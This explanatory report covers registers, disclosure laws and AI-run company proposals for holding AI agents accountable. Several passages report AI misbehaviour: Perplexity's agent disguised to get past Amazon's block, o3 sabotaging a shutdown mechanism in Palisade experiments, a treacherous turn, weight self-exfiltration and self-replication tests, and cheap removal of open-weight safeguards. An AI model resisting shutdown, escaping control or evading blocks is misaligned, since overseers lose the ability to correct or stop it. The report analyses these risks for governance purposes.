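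These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. AI systems in the second group do not have to go in the database. An ordinary shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk in either category.

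California has had a narrower law on bots since July 2019. It bans using a bot to communicate online with people in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, if the purpose is to deceive them in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A clear statement that the account is a bot satisfies the law, even if it doesn't name the operator. Because the law requires intent, it may also not cover many agents. The man who asked for a dishwasher, for example, never told his agent to pass as human and may not know that it did.

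Under New York's RAISE Act, large developers of the most advanced models have had to register with the state since November 2026, and the Act itself takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Hadfield wrote her 2026 article, the United States had no register specifically for AI. New York now has one, but it would help a victim only if she already knew which developer's model the agent used.

In 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each model was, what data they had used, and what they knew about its abilities and risks. That register was meant to show the government what companies were building, whereas a register of agents is meant to help people sue.

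China has gone further than the United States in registering AI services. Hadfield notes that China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, companies must file details with the internet regulator if their services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. An official can use the filing to find the company behind a chatbot, but not the instance or the user responsible for a particular message.

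| Law | Who has to act | What it reveals | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law | Anyone using a bot to deceive people about a sale or a vote | That the account is a bot | July 2019 |
| Chinese filing rules | Companies offering certain algorithms and chatbots | The company and its service | 2022 and 2023 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people | That the system is AI | 2 August 2026 |
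| New York RAISE Act, registration | Large developers of advanced models | The developer | November 2026 |
| EU AI Act, database | Providers of systems for most listed high-risk uses | The provider and the system | 2 December 2027 |

Several proposals would go further. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) reports that US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which calls for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and corporate networks. Such standards might help an organisation find an unknown agent on its systems faster, but finding the agent would not by itself reveal its operator. Argentina and Delaware have considered bills to create legal entities that AI agents would run.

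### When a platform can refuse an agent that identifies itself

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and changed its software to get past Amazon's attempt to block it. Amazon wanted such agents to identify themselves. Perplexity argued that the assistant acted for the user, with the user's permission, and was entitled to go wherever the user could.

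In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary order barring Perplexity from using Comet's assistant in customers' password-protected accounts. She found that Perplexity probably had the users' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court suspended the order later that month.

Amazon relied mainly on laws against unauthorised computer access, since no general law required the assistant to identify itself. The dispute shows why an honest company may want its agent to stay unidentified. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, and it can block a competitor's assistant only if it can recognise that assistant. A duty to identify agents could therefore help large platforms exclude competitors as well as fraudsters.

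The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would offer access in exchange for registration. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* links it to earlier proposals that Congress never adopted, including Francis Fukuyama's "middleware", independent software between a platform and its users. Platforms that deploy their own agents may otherwise shape what users see and buy even more than they do now.

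The US Senate discussion draft from June would give people the right to have an agent manage their accounts on any platform with more than 50 million US customers a month. The company offering the agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It could register by declaring that it meets the FTC's terms, and the FTC or an approved certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. No single agent company or platform could own an approved certification body or provide most of its revenue. The FTC could deregister a company that broke the rules.

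Platforms would be allowed, but not required, to turn away agents from unregistered companies. If a platform refused an agent on security or privacy grounds, it would have to report its reasons to the FTC, and the agent's company could appeal. Under such a law, Perplexity would have a good reason to identify its assistant, because Amazon could no longer exclude it simply for being a competitor.

This exchange removes one obstacle to voluntary registration, but the register would list companies rather than their individual agents. People who run agents only for themselves would also count as providers and have to register, which might discourage hobbyists. The draft would also do little about agents that attack strangers, because their operators don't ask platforms for access.

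The bill's rules on records were also written for users. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the version Warner introduced requires agents to keep records of their actions. Under the June draft, an agent must show these records to its user on request, but the user may also tell it to delete them. A user whose agent cheated a seller could therefore have the records deleted before the seller learned the user's name, unless another law required the user to keep them.

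## How well comparable registers have worked

Proposals for agent registers rely on comparisons with older registers. Hadfield points to company registration, and the August 2026 workshop compared its identifiers to licence plates. Researchers and auditors have tested several such registers, with mixed results. Some of the failures would probably recur with AI agents.

### Checking who registers a company

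*Corporate service providers* form companies and sell them to clients. Often the client wants a *shell company*, which makes and sells nothing but can own property or hold a bank account. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that sets standards against money laundering, says governments must be able to find the real owner of every company. Its standards therefore require providers to check their clients' identities.

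To test whether firms that set up companies ask customers for proof of identity, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company and asked what identity documents they would need (Sharman 2014, *Global Shell Games*). They randomly chose which customer each firm heard from. Some customers seemed harmless, while others looked like corrupt officials or people financing terrorism. About half of the replies did not ask for certified photo identification, and a quarter asked for no photo identification at all. Firms were warier of customers who might be linked to terrorism, but otherwise they treated risky customers much like safe ones.

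Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, give fuller results from a related experiment, with more than 2,000 requests to 1,639 providers.

| Provider's response | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| No reply | 46.9% |
| Refused to help | 10.1% |
| Asked for certified photo ID | 17.5% |
| Asked for photo ID without certification | 16.6% |
| Asked for no photo ID | 8.9% |

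About one request in four therefore produced an offer that fell short of the standards. Allred and colleagues conclude that a criminal would find a willing provider within four attempts on average. If each provider's answer is independent of the others, ten emails would give him a 95% chance of finding one. The researchers did not buy the companies, but Sharman had earlier followed 45 providers to the final step, and none changed its requirements along the way. The true failure rate may be higher, because the researchers could only write to providers that were easy to find.

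Providers in tax havens did best, asking for certified identification in response to 36.5% of requests, compared with about 13% in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD and 9.6% in developing countries. Allred and colleagues suggest that this is because tax havens depend heavily on selling companies and would suffer if the FATF blacklisted them. A country's FATF rating on company ownership was a poor guide, explaining less than 4% of the variation in how its providers responded.

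Reminding providers of the rules did not help overall. In tax havens, emails that mentioned possible penalties reduced the share of fully compliant replies from 40% to 24%, apparently because some careful providers ignored the email. US providers reacted to a false claim that the Internal Revenue Service, the national tax authority, enforced the standards, perhaps because they took a familiar enforcer more seriously than a distant one. The European Union and Britain tightened their rules in 2015, after the first of these experiments, so providers there may have become stricter.

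From 2024, the US Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their owners directly to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime office. The following March, FinCEN (2025) issued an interim rule that exempted companies formed in the United States, leaving the duty only on foreign companies registered to do business there. The register had been collecting names for little more than a year, too short a time to show whether it helped investigators. Under the interim rule, an operator can form a US company to run agents without telling FinCEN who owns the company.

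### Accurate records and useful ones

People who register a web address must give their name and contact details to a *registrar*, the business that sells the address. For years, anyone could look up these details in a public system called WHOIS. In a study for ICANN, researchers sampled 1,419 records. According to ITPro's *ICANN*, they checked the registrants' addresses against postal records and maps, and searched for the registrants in telephone listings. PR Newswire's *Authoritative Study of Domain Name Data Accuracy Released* (2010) reports that only 23% of the records were fully accurate and 8% were patently false, but about 75% eventually led the researchers to the registrant. Accuracy alone understates how useful the register was, because a record with an old phone number can still help an investigator.

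Later surveys reported much better results, partly because they applied easier tests. Murphy (2016), in *Survey says most Whois records "accurate"*, reports that 97% of records contained an email address or phone number that worked. ICANN (2018) found that 82.2% of records had every contact detail in the required format. Neither figure shows that the registrants' names were real. A fraudster can open a free email account under an invented name, and the record will pass both tests.

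A register can also be accurate on average but unreliable in the cases that matter most to enforcement. Suppose fraudsters hold 50 of 1,000 web addresses and registered 40 of them under false names, while all other holders gave their real names. The register is 96% accurate overall, but it has false names for 80% of the fraudsters' addresses, which are the ones victims need to trace.

Registries can correct some errors after registration. Registry Services, the company that runs the .us register, audits samples of its records and investigates complaints from outsiders, according to its *usTLD WHOIS Accuracy Annual Report 2025* (2025). An agent register would also need someone to audit records and investigate complaints.

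### When entries lapse

Even an accurate entry becomes less useful when a company moves or closes. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for organisations that take part in financial transactions, therefore comes up for renewal every year. Regulators introduced it after struggling during the 2008 financial crisis to work out which companies owed money to whom. Accredited issuers check each organisation's details against an authoritative source, such as a national company register. According to the *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the system, 87.64% of records were fully corroborated at the end of February 2026. Issuers took four days on average to resolve a challenge to an entry.

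Many organisations skip the yearly check. GLEIF's *The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a renewal rate of 57.1%. LEI Worldwide, which sells the codes, calculated from GLEIF's April statistics that 38% of codes belonging to operating organisations had lapsed. The share was 60% in the United States and 55% in Britain, but only 15% in India. A lapsed code still refers to the same company, but nobody has recently confirmed the company's details.

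LEI Worldwide attributes India's result to the country's central bank, which ties the codes to companies' banking. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, had earlier given a similar explanation for lapses in Europe, where the rules required financial firms to renew their own codes but did not require the same of the unsupervised companies they traded with. LEI Worldwide also suspects that sellers in the United States and Britain compete to issue new codes and neglect renewals, but this is less convincing because GLEIF lists the United States among the five least competitive markets for the codes.

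### Finding the name in time

In the United States, most drones have to carry *Remote ID*, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a digital licence plate. The drone broadcasts an identification number and its location by a short-range signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Drones with the system built in by the manufacturer also broadcast the operator's location. Police can use the number to get the owner's name from the FAA, whose register is not public.

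Tracing a drone's owner through Remote ID was slow in practice. *Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the local, state and tribal police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID. An officer who picked up a number had to send it to one of 25 FAA agents, who served the whole country and also helped investigate drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this process said it would significantly delay their response. GAO did not interview a representative sample, but a two-day wait is too long for an officer watching a drone over a stadium. By January 2026, according to GAO, the FAA had documented a system through which authorised users could look up owners.

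The compliance rate is harder to establish. The FAA required operators to comply from September 2023 but allowed leniency until March 2024, because many would find the deadline difficult or impossible to meet. In an earlier audit, GAO had told the FAA to obtain the data it needed to evaluate compliance and enforcement for small drones. Without a compliance rate, police cannot tell how often a dangerous drone will have a number to look up.

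It has become harder for investigators to find out who registered a website, while drone investigators are gaining access to such information. After the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, ICANN let registrars hide personal details in WHOIS. Investigators who could once look up a name themselves now usually have to ask the registrar, which decides whether the request is justified. It is unclear how many investigations this has delayed or stopped. The workshop's register would also hide names and release them on request, so it could protect privacy but cause similar delays.

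### Real names without better behaviour

South Korea's real-name rule went further than most registers. Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea* reports that websites checked each commenter's resident registration number, similar to a US Social Security number. In 2007 the rule covered sites with more than 300,000 visitors, and a year later it was extended to those with more than 100,000.

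The South Korean law had little measured effect on abuse. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). The effect may have varied by type of post. On some bulletin boards, insults became rarer in replies but not in opening posts, and fewer people took part. According to Infopackets, people who wanted to post abuse could move to foreign sites, which the law did not cover.

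Identification is only one of the steps that lead to a sanction, which may help explain the result. If victims took action over one abusive comment in 100, at most 1% of abusive comments would lead to a sanction, even if every website knew every commenter's name.

The rule also caused serious harm. In 2011, hackers stole the details of a number of users equal to about 70% of the population. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the eight judges who unanimously struck the rule down a year later thought it discouraged people from voicing dissent for fear of punishment. If they were right, the rule changed behaviour, but mainly among people who had done nothing wrong. In January 2021, the court also struck down a separate real-name rule for election periods. *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (ElectionJudgments,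 2021) explains that this rule violated both anonymous speech and people's right to control information about themselves.

### What would carry over to AI agents

These registers differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature, but those in tax havens and India did better where someone had a strong reason to check an entry or keep it current.

| Register | Who checks a new entry | What outsiders can see | What a lapse costs |
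|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | The provider that forms the company, if it checks at all | The company's name, but often not its owner | The state may dissolve the company |
| Web addresses | The registrar, mainly by testing contact details | The address, but since 2018 usually not the owner's name | The website stops working |
| Drones | The FAA records what the owner enters | A number and a location, within radio range | A possible penalty, if the FAA finds out |
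| South Korean comments | The website, against a national identity number | Whatever name the site displays | The user cannot comment |
| LEI | An accredited issuer, against an authoritative source | The whole entry | Little, unless a bank or regulator insists on renewal |

Owners of web addresses renew their registrations because their sites would otherwise go offline, but they can renew by paying the fee, even if the name in the record is false. Renewal therefore improves a register's accuracy only if somebody checks the details again.

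Nobody could check every agent by hand. If the shopping app started a million instances in a day and a clerk spent five minutes on each, the work would take more than 83,000 hours. A registrar could instead check the company behind the app once a year and let its software issue identifiers automatically. This would make checking at entry practical, but it would confirm only the operator's identity.

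Applicants could also search for a careless registrar much faster than Findley and colleagues' fictitious consultants did. Even if registrars improved so much that only 1% accepted a false identity, an applicant who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of finding one that did, and an AI agent could send the applications in minutes. A high average standard would therefore offer little protection if businesses accepted identifiers from every registrar.

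Banks and platforms could refuse identifiers from registrars that do not check properly. Browser makers already do something similar with the companies that issue website certificates. In 2011, they stopped trusting the Dutch issuer DigiNotar after an intruder used its systems to create false certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Issuers have a reason to be careful because they could lose all their customers, and browsers can reject an issuer's certificates automatically across millions of websites. The same approach would work for agents if a few large gatekeepers agreed on which registrars to trust.

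A visible mark is less useful on an agent than on a drone. People can still see a drone that lacks Remote ID, but an agent without an identifier can pass for a human customer. Fifty copies of an agent can also share one key, whereas a transmitter stays in one drone. The drone's signal can lead an officer to its operator in a nearby field. An agent has no such location, so the victim has to rely on the register to learn who operates it.

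Lapsed registrations are easier to handle for short-lived agents, because an identifier for a twenty-minute task can expire automatically when the task ends and nobody has to renew it. But the register still has to keep the record linking the identifier to its operator long enough for a victim to sue, and it has to keep the operator's details current. A bank could enforce this by suspending the operator's payments when its registration lapses, similar to the arrangement in India.

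The number of requests for names would depend on how often agents cause trouble, and might be manageable even with very many agents. If a million agents started each day and one in 10,000 led to a request, 25 staff would each handle four requests a day. At one in 100, they would each have 400, and the register would need to automate its answers or let investigators search it directly. Either would shorten the wait, but would also make it easier to uncover the names of people who had done nothing wrong.

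## Companies run by AI agents

A register can lead a victim to an agent's operator, but the agent owns nothing that a court could take. Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI. It would give the victim both an owner to find and assets to claim. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Officials in Argentina and Delaware have drafted laws for similar companies.

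### How an A-corp would work

Suppose a woman puts $20,000 into an A-corp that resells used dishwashers. The public record names her as the owner, and nobody can take over her stake without recording the change. An AI agent receives the company's master key, a private key that lets it spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. This managing agent gives other agents delegation tokens that authorize narrower tasks, such as writing listings or spending up to $300 on a dishwasher.

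Every act with a valid signature would legally count as the act of the A-corp, a company run by AI agents, however those agents divide the work. An A-corp could not avoid liability the way an ordinary company sometimes can, by showing that an employee acted outside his job, because the law would recognise no separate agent who could be held responsible.

Suppose the listing agent describes a leaking dishwasher as sound, and the leak ruins the buyer's floor, which costs $12,000 to repair. The buyer takes the signed listing to the register, finds the company and its owner, and sues. If she wins, the court takes $12,000 from the company. The A-corp supplies thin identity by tying the listing to a company and its owner, so she does not need to know which model wrote it or whether that instance still exists.

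Signatures work well for sales, because a buyer can refuse an unsigned offer. They work less well for harm to strangers, such as the break-ins in the home-network story. An A-corp's agent could sign its contracts and leave its break-ins unsigned. Under the rule Arbel and colleagues propose, the break-ins would not legally count as the company's acts. A court would need another rule for unsigned acts, and investigators would have to connect them to the company through network logs and payment records.

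### How ownership is supposed to produce one agent

Thick identity requires a sanction to reach the unit whose goals led to the act. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to turn into such units by themselves, so they do not rely on courts to find them. Their argument, the *resource constraint thesis*, is that whatever an agent's goal, it needs money and, above all, computing power, without which it cannot run. If agents can hold these resources only through an A-corp, the agent with the master key has a strong reason to be careful about sharing it.

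In one example, a user has told one instance of Claude to book a flight to Istanbul, while another instance has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The Istanbul instance holds an A-corp's key, and the Copenhagen instance asks for a share of control. The Istanbul instance does not know whether the other would spend the company's money on the Copenhagen flight. It therefore gives the other instance permission only for a small job at first, such as comparing the prices of cars to the airport, and grants more permissions as its confidence grows. The Copenhagen instance accepts because it can do nothing without the company's resources. Even agents with quite different goals could work for an A-corp on narrow permissions. In return, the company could let them use some of its resources for their own purposes.

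Some keyholders will mistakenly trust an agent whose goals conflict with their own. If both gain broad control, each has a reason to spend the company's money before the other does, and the company soon runs out. Over time, the companies that survive should be those whose managers share the same goals. A fine on such a company would affect the agents that share those goals, and no outsider would have to count them.

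This prediction comes from economic theory, and nobody has tested it on a real A-corp. The first difficulty is that the keyholder has to judge what other agents want. Arbel and colleagues accept that agents may be unsure even of their own goals, and rely on selection to remove the companies whose keyholders guess wrong. But selection takes time, and a failing company can harm customers before it disappears.

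Agents can also share a goal without sharing property. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no common fund to protect. If similar agents had belonged to 20 different A-corps, a fine on one company would not have affected the other 19.

Selection also rewards profit, whether or not it is lawful. Suppose 100 honest A-corps grow by 10% a year. Another 100 make their money by fraud and grow by 25%, but each year the courts catch one in ten and confiscate all its assets. The fraudulent group's total wealth grows by 12.5% a year, since 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125. After five years it has risen by 80%, compared with 61% for the honest group. If the courts caught one in five, the fraudulent group would not grow. Selection therefore favours law-abiding companies only where enforcement already works fairly well.

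### Do agents value the company's survival?

A fine does little to deter an agent whose task ends before the fine arrives. The A-corp partly solves this problem because its managing agent works for as long as the business lasts. That agent will need money to buy stock next year, so it has a reason to avoid fines, and it can supervise the short-lived agents. An A-corp set up for a single job does not solve the problem.

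Arbel and colleagues go further and predict that agents will come to treat the company's survival much like their own, because companies with such agents should outcompete the rest. They acknowledge that an instance may still care about its own continuation. They also cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. It resisted less when the prompt used "the machine" instead of "yourself" in the instruction to allow a shutdown, but the other models showed no such difference. Models that resisted without being warned that the computer held their only copy did so more often when the prompt included that warning.

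The paper interprets this as a sign that some models extend their self-interest to copies of themselves. The results also show that a few words in a prompt can change how a model treats its own shutdown. They are weak evidence about loyalty to a company, because none of the models had a company to be loyal to.

The owner can also weaken the agents' stake. According to a footnote in the paper, she might take all the money out as dividends and close the company. An agent that expects this has less reason to protect the company's assets. According to the same footnote, an owner might prefer to let successful agents spend some of the money on their own goals. But she has no reason to offer this if they work just as well without it.

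Keeping resources inside companies might also discourage a model from escaping its developer by copying its weights elsewhere. The copy would need computing power, and sellers could not enforce a contract with an unregistered agent. However, this would only deter a copy that has to pay for computing power, and the agent that Symantec caught was designed to run on AI services it had hijacked.

### Thousands of thinly funded companies

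The owner of the dishwasher business could split her $20,000 evenly among 20 A-corps. The buyer with the ruined floor could then collect only $1,000 of her $12,000 claim. If agents did the paperwork, running 20 companies might cost little more than running one.

In a footnote, Arbel and colleagues say they expect registration fees and the need to fund each company to discourage people from creating too many. Splitting a business would also get in the way of its work, and they point out that the telephone company AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

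But smaller businesses have done something similar. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued Carlton, a shareholder in ten taxi companies. The company responsible had two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 on each. New York's highest court held that a company's lack of money was not enough to make its shareholder personally liable.

Courts sometimes hold owners liable for a company's debts, which lawyers call *piercing the corporate veil*. They may do this if an owner gave the company too little money, mixed its money with her own or used the company to hide a fraud. Arbel and colleagues rely on this doctrine and want courts to apply it firmly to A-corps, because they are so easy to create. An owner who orders a wrongful act, or who negligently builds a harmful system, would be liable even if the court didn't pierce the veil.

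Veil-piercing is an uncertain remedy, especially for victims who had no prior dealings with the company. Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 reported US cases found that courts pierced the veil in 40% of them. The share was 42% in contract cases but 31% in tort cases, where the victim often had no chance to check the company beforehand. Reported cases are not a random sample, so the rates across all cases may differ. The victim also has to pay to argue for veil-piercing in addition to the original claim.

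### Limited liability as an inducement

Arbel and colleagues would keep limited liability for the owners of A-corps. They argue that making an owner pay for harm she had no practical way to prevent would deter nothing, and that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, just as it encourages them to start ordinary companies. A legislature might still prefer to make owners fully liable if people can use A-corps to avoid paying. Arbel and colleagues are willing to expand owners' liability if experience shows that victims need it.

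The first reason is too strong. The dishwasher owner cannot read every listing, but she decides how many agents to run, how much testing to pay for and whether to buy insurance. Shavell's judgment-proof problem applies here too. If her business could cause $200,000 of damage and she can lose only $20,000, she has a reason to run too many agents, test them too little and buy too little insurance.

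Limited liability also stops being useful as an inducement if the law makes A-corps compulsory, as the paper proposes it eventually should, because owners would have to register anyway. It is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary offer to owners who register early and fund or insure the company properly.

### Sudden betrayal and concentrated power

Arbel and colleagues say they use words like "want" only to describe behaviour. This answers the objection that their proposal treats software as conscious, with human wants and fears, but it does not explain the mixed results of the experiments with fines.

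An A-corp could also help an AI system collect money before what AI safety researchers call a *treacherous turn*, in which a system that has behaved well stops doing so once it is powerful enough. The paper argues that such a system would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and confiscate what a registered company owns. It adds that a lawful way to get rich would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to stop a rebel.

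Confiscation works only if somebody acts before the money moves. The argument about other A-corps also assumes that their agents have different goals. If most of those agents run on the same model, they might join the rebellion instead. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that legislatures could require developers to train models in more varied ways.

Successful A-corps might also come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues respond that without A-corps, the profits of automation may go to a few AI companies instead. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries, or allow only those with a good record to grow large. These measures depend on people keeping control of their governments while A-corps own much of the wealth.

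The historian Yuval Noah Harari raised a similar concern about Argentina's plan, warning that company status would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), by the three scholars behind the A-corp, replies that agents are entering those systems anyway and argues that it is better for them to do so under registered names, with assets that a court can reach. That would make it easier to hold an A-corp to account for breaking the law, but would not limit the influence it could gain lawfully.

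### Companies with nobody behind them

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that US law might already let software control a company with no human members. In his proposal, someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), signs an agreement that binds it to follow a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. Many states dissolve an LLC that goes too long without members, often after 90 days, so Bayern also considered having two companies own each other. It is unsettled whether courts would accept either arrangement.

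In a July 2026 op-ed, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) recall that a 2023 essay in *Science*, which Nay co-wrote, argued that nothing in the law of several US states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Nay heads the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. Government Technology reports that she had earlier told a state commission that AI probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because the process has too many "human touches". Both claims could be true, since a human could start the company and then leave.

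A victim of such a company could still sue it and collect from its assets. But no owner would lose money or answer questions, and thin identity would lead only to the company's name. Lynn LoPucki warned in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is most useful. He also feared that they would move to whichever country or state regulated them least.

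Arbel and colleagues describe LoPucki as favouring a ban on businesses run by algorithms. Their A-corp differs from the companies he feared because it must have identifiable human owners. Arbel and colleagues would make access to American customers and computing power depend on compliance, to stop companies from moving to lax jurisdictions. This could work on a company that needs those customers, but not on a criminal one that steals its computing power.

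Other critics doubt that a new entity is necessary. Hadfield and colleagues note that tort law, property law and ordinary companies can already hold people accountable for what agents do, without giving AI any rights. They also worry that people would evade liability by shifting it onto an agent. In the dishwasher case, an ordinary company that answered for everything its agents did would serve the buyer just as well. The A-corp's main advantage is that the signature connects the listing to the company, and a legislature could require signatures without creating a new kind of company. The A-corp also lacks a human officer whom a court could question and replace, which Rajagopalan considers essential.

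### Argentina's automated companies

Argentine law does not currently recognise a company without people, according to the newspaper El Cronista. On 29 May 2026, the government sent Congress a bill that would allow companies run entirely by AI agents. The bill's preliminary draft, the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), covers these companies in a single article. Under the draft, a company counts as automated if it does business through AI agents or autonomous algorithms and needs no employees or other people for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles of association and include "Automatizada" in its name. It is liable with its own assets for any harm its agents cause.

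The draft requires every company to have at least one member, or owner, and to identify its members in its articles. A member can be another company, and one single-member company can own another, so the name on the register may lead to a chain of companies. The draft forbids hidden members and people who lend their names to others, and makes both liable without limit.

A company's members normally risk only what they agreed to contribute. A court could set this protection aside if they used the company to break the law or defeat other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove that the members intended to defraud anyone, which is often hard to prove.

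In the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the three A-corp scholars call the Argentine rule "a label, not a leash" and object that without registers, keys or disclosure of the real owners, a victim could not find the company to sue. The preliminary draft partly meets this objection, because it requires most companies to register and lets anyone consult the files free of charge. *Simple companies* are exempt from registration, but their members do not get the usual limit on liability. But the article on automated companies has no equivalent of the A-corp's signatures, so the register helps a buyer who knows the seller's name but not someone whose router an unknown agent has entered.

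A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, covers both automated companies and the identification of real owners. Hadfield and colleagues report that the government's bill was still before Congress in late August. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026.

### Delaware's test programme

More than two million companies are legally based in Delaware, so other states may copy its laws. In July 2025, a resolution recorded in LegiList's *HJR 7* directed the state's AI commission to design a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised trial in which businesses can ask for exemptions from specific rules. The resulting draft bill, dated 2 June 2026, is the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). It would create the *artificial intelligence company*, or AIC, which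 has one owner and an AI agent as its manager.

Each trial could last up to two years. An AIC could deal only with companies and other organisations, not individuals. Before any dealings, it would have to disclose its owner's name, its registration number and the limits on the owner's liability. The agent would have to record its actions, and the owner would have to keep the records for at least two years after the trial. The Secretary of State could suspend the trial and order the AIC to dissolve.

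For laws that depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind, the draft would also have courts presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Courts would also presume that the agent and the company knew anything the agent could derive from its training, which could be a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet.

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that limited liability is the incentive to take part. In return, the owner would have to put in a minimum amount of money set by the Secretary of State. If the AIC had too little capital when it caused harm, the owner would lose part of the protection. The owner would also be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or knowingly letting it act outside its stated purpose. These rules would make thinly funded companies less useful for avoiding liability,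 if the minimum is high enough. It may be hard to judge how much is enough, because the draft allows any lawful business except banking. When a reporter raised the example of a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz replied "fair enough", but said he did not think a company would try it.

Another rule might remove the shield altogether. The owner must keep adding money so that the AIC's assets exceed its debts by more than the minimum, and creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the minimum is $50,000 and an AIC with $100,000 loses a $1 million lawsuit. It would then need more than $1,050,000 in assets, so the owner would have to add over $950,000. Read literally, this rule makes the owner pay the whole debt. But under the draft, owners are also not liable for an AIC's debts merely because they own it. A court would have to reconcile the two rules, and would probably favour the owner, given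 what Zeberkiewicz says about the bill's purpose.

| | Who can own it | What connects an act to the company | When the owner pays more than her stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Identifiable humans | A signature on each act | If a court pierces the veil or she was personally at fault |
| Argentine draft | People or companies | No special mechanism | If members misuse the company or hide their role |
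| Delaware draft | During the trial, one Delaware company or similar entity | Disclosure to customers and the agent's records | If the AIC has too little capital, or for fraud and similar misconduct |

Nobody had introduced the Delaware bill by the end of June, and a state representative told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. By December there was no sign of earlier action. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out a possible conflict of interest, because the official who would run the trial promoted it with the founder of the company building it.

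The draft does not guarantee a human owner either. In general, an AIC's owner could be a living person or a Delaware company, but only organisations could apply for the trial. Because the applicant becomes the owner, no AIC in the trial would belong directly to a person. A Delaware LLC can form without naming its owners. Each application must name a human contact, but that person need not own anything.

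One AIC could not own another, which would prevent the simplest version of Bayern's circular arrangement. But that rule alone would not stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC. The second AIC could own another LLC that owns the first AIC, and the circle would contain no human owner. The committee that approves applications could refuse such a structure if it noticed it. A duty to name the people at the end of every ownership chain would be more reliable.

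## Enforcement when no responsible person can be found

A duty to name the people at the end of every ownership chain works only if operators register. Someone who uses agents for fraud can download an open-weight model, run it under a false name and never apply for an identifier. There may also be no living person to name. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, even a perfect investigation would trace it only to its dead owner.

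### How likely this is

Operators who hide are already a practical problem. Nobody has publicly named the people behind MJ Rathbun, exploit_agent or the attack on 1,200 websites. Agents with no operator at all are still mostly hypothetical, though Leibo and colleagues expect them to become common.

Both kinds of agent are harder to stop if they run on open-weight models, because no AI provider can cut them off. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, estimates that these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the true gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. Even a gap of eight months is short compared with the years that legislators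 may take to pass a law.

According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, users can also cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and disable other safeguards, such as separate monitoring models.

AISI has also tested some of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. On 11 tasks, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at simplified versions of the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to get a copy running elsewhere and keep it running.

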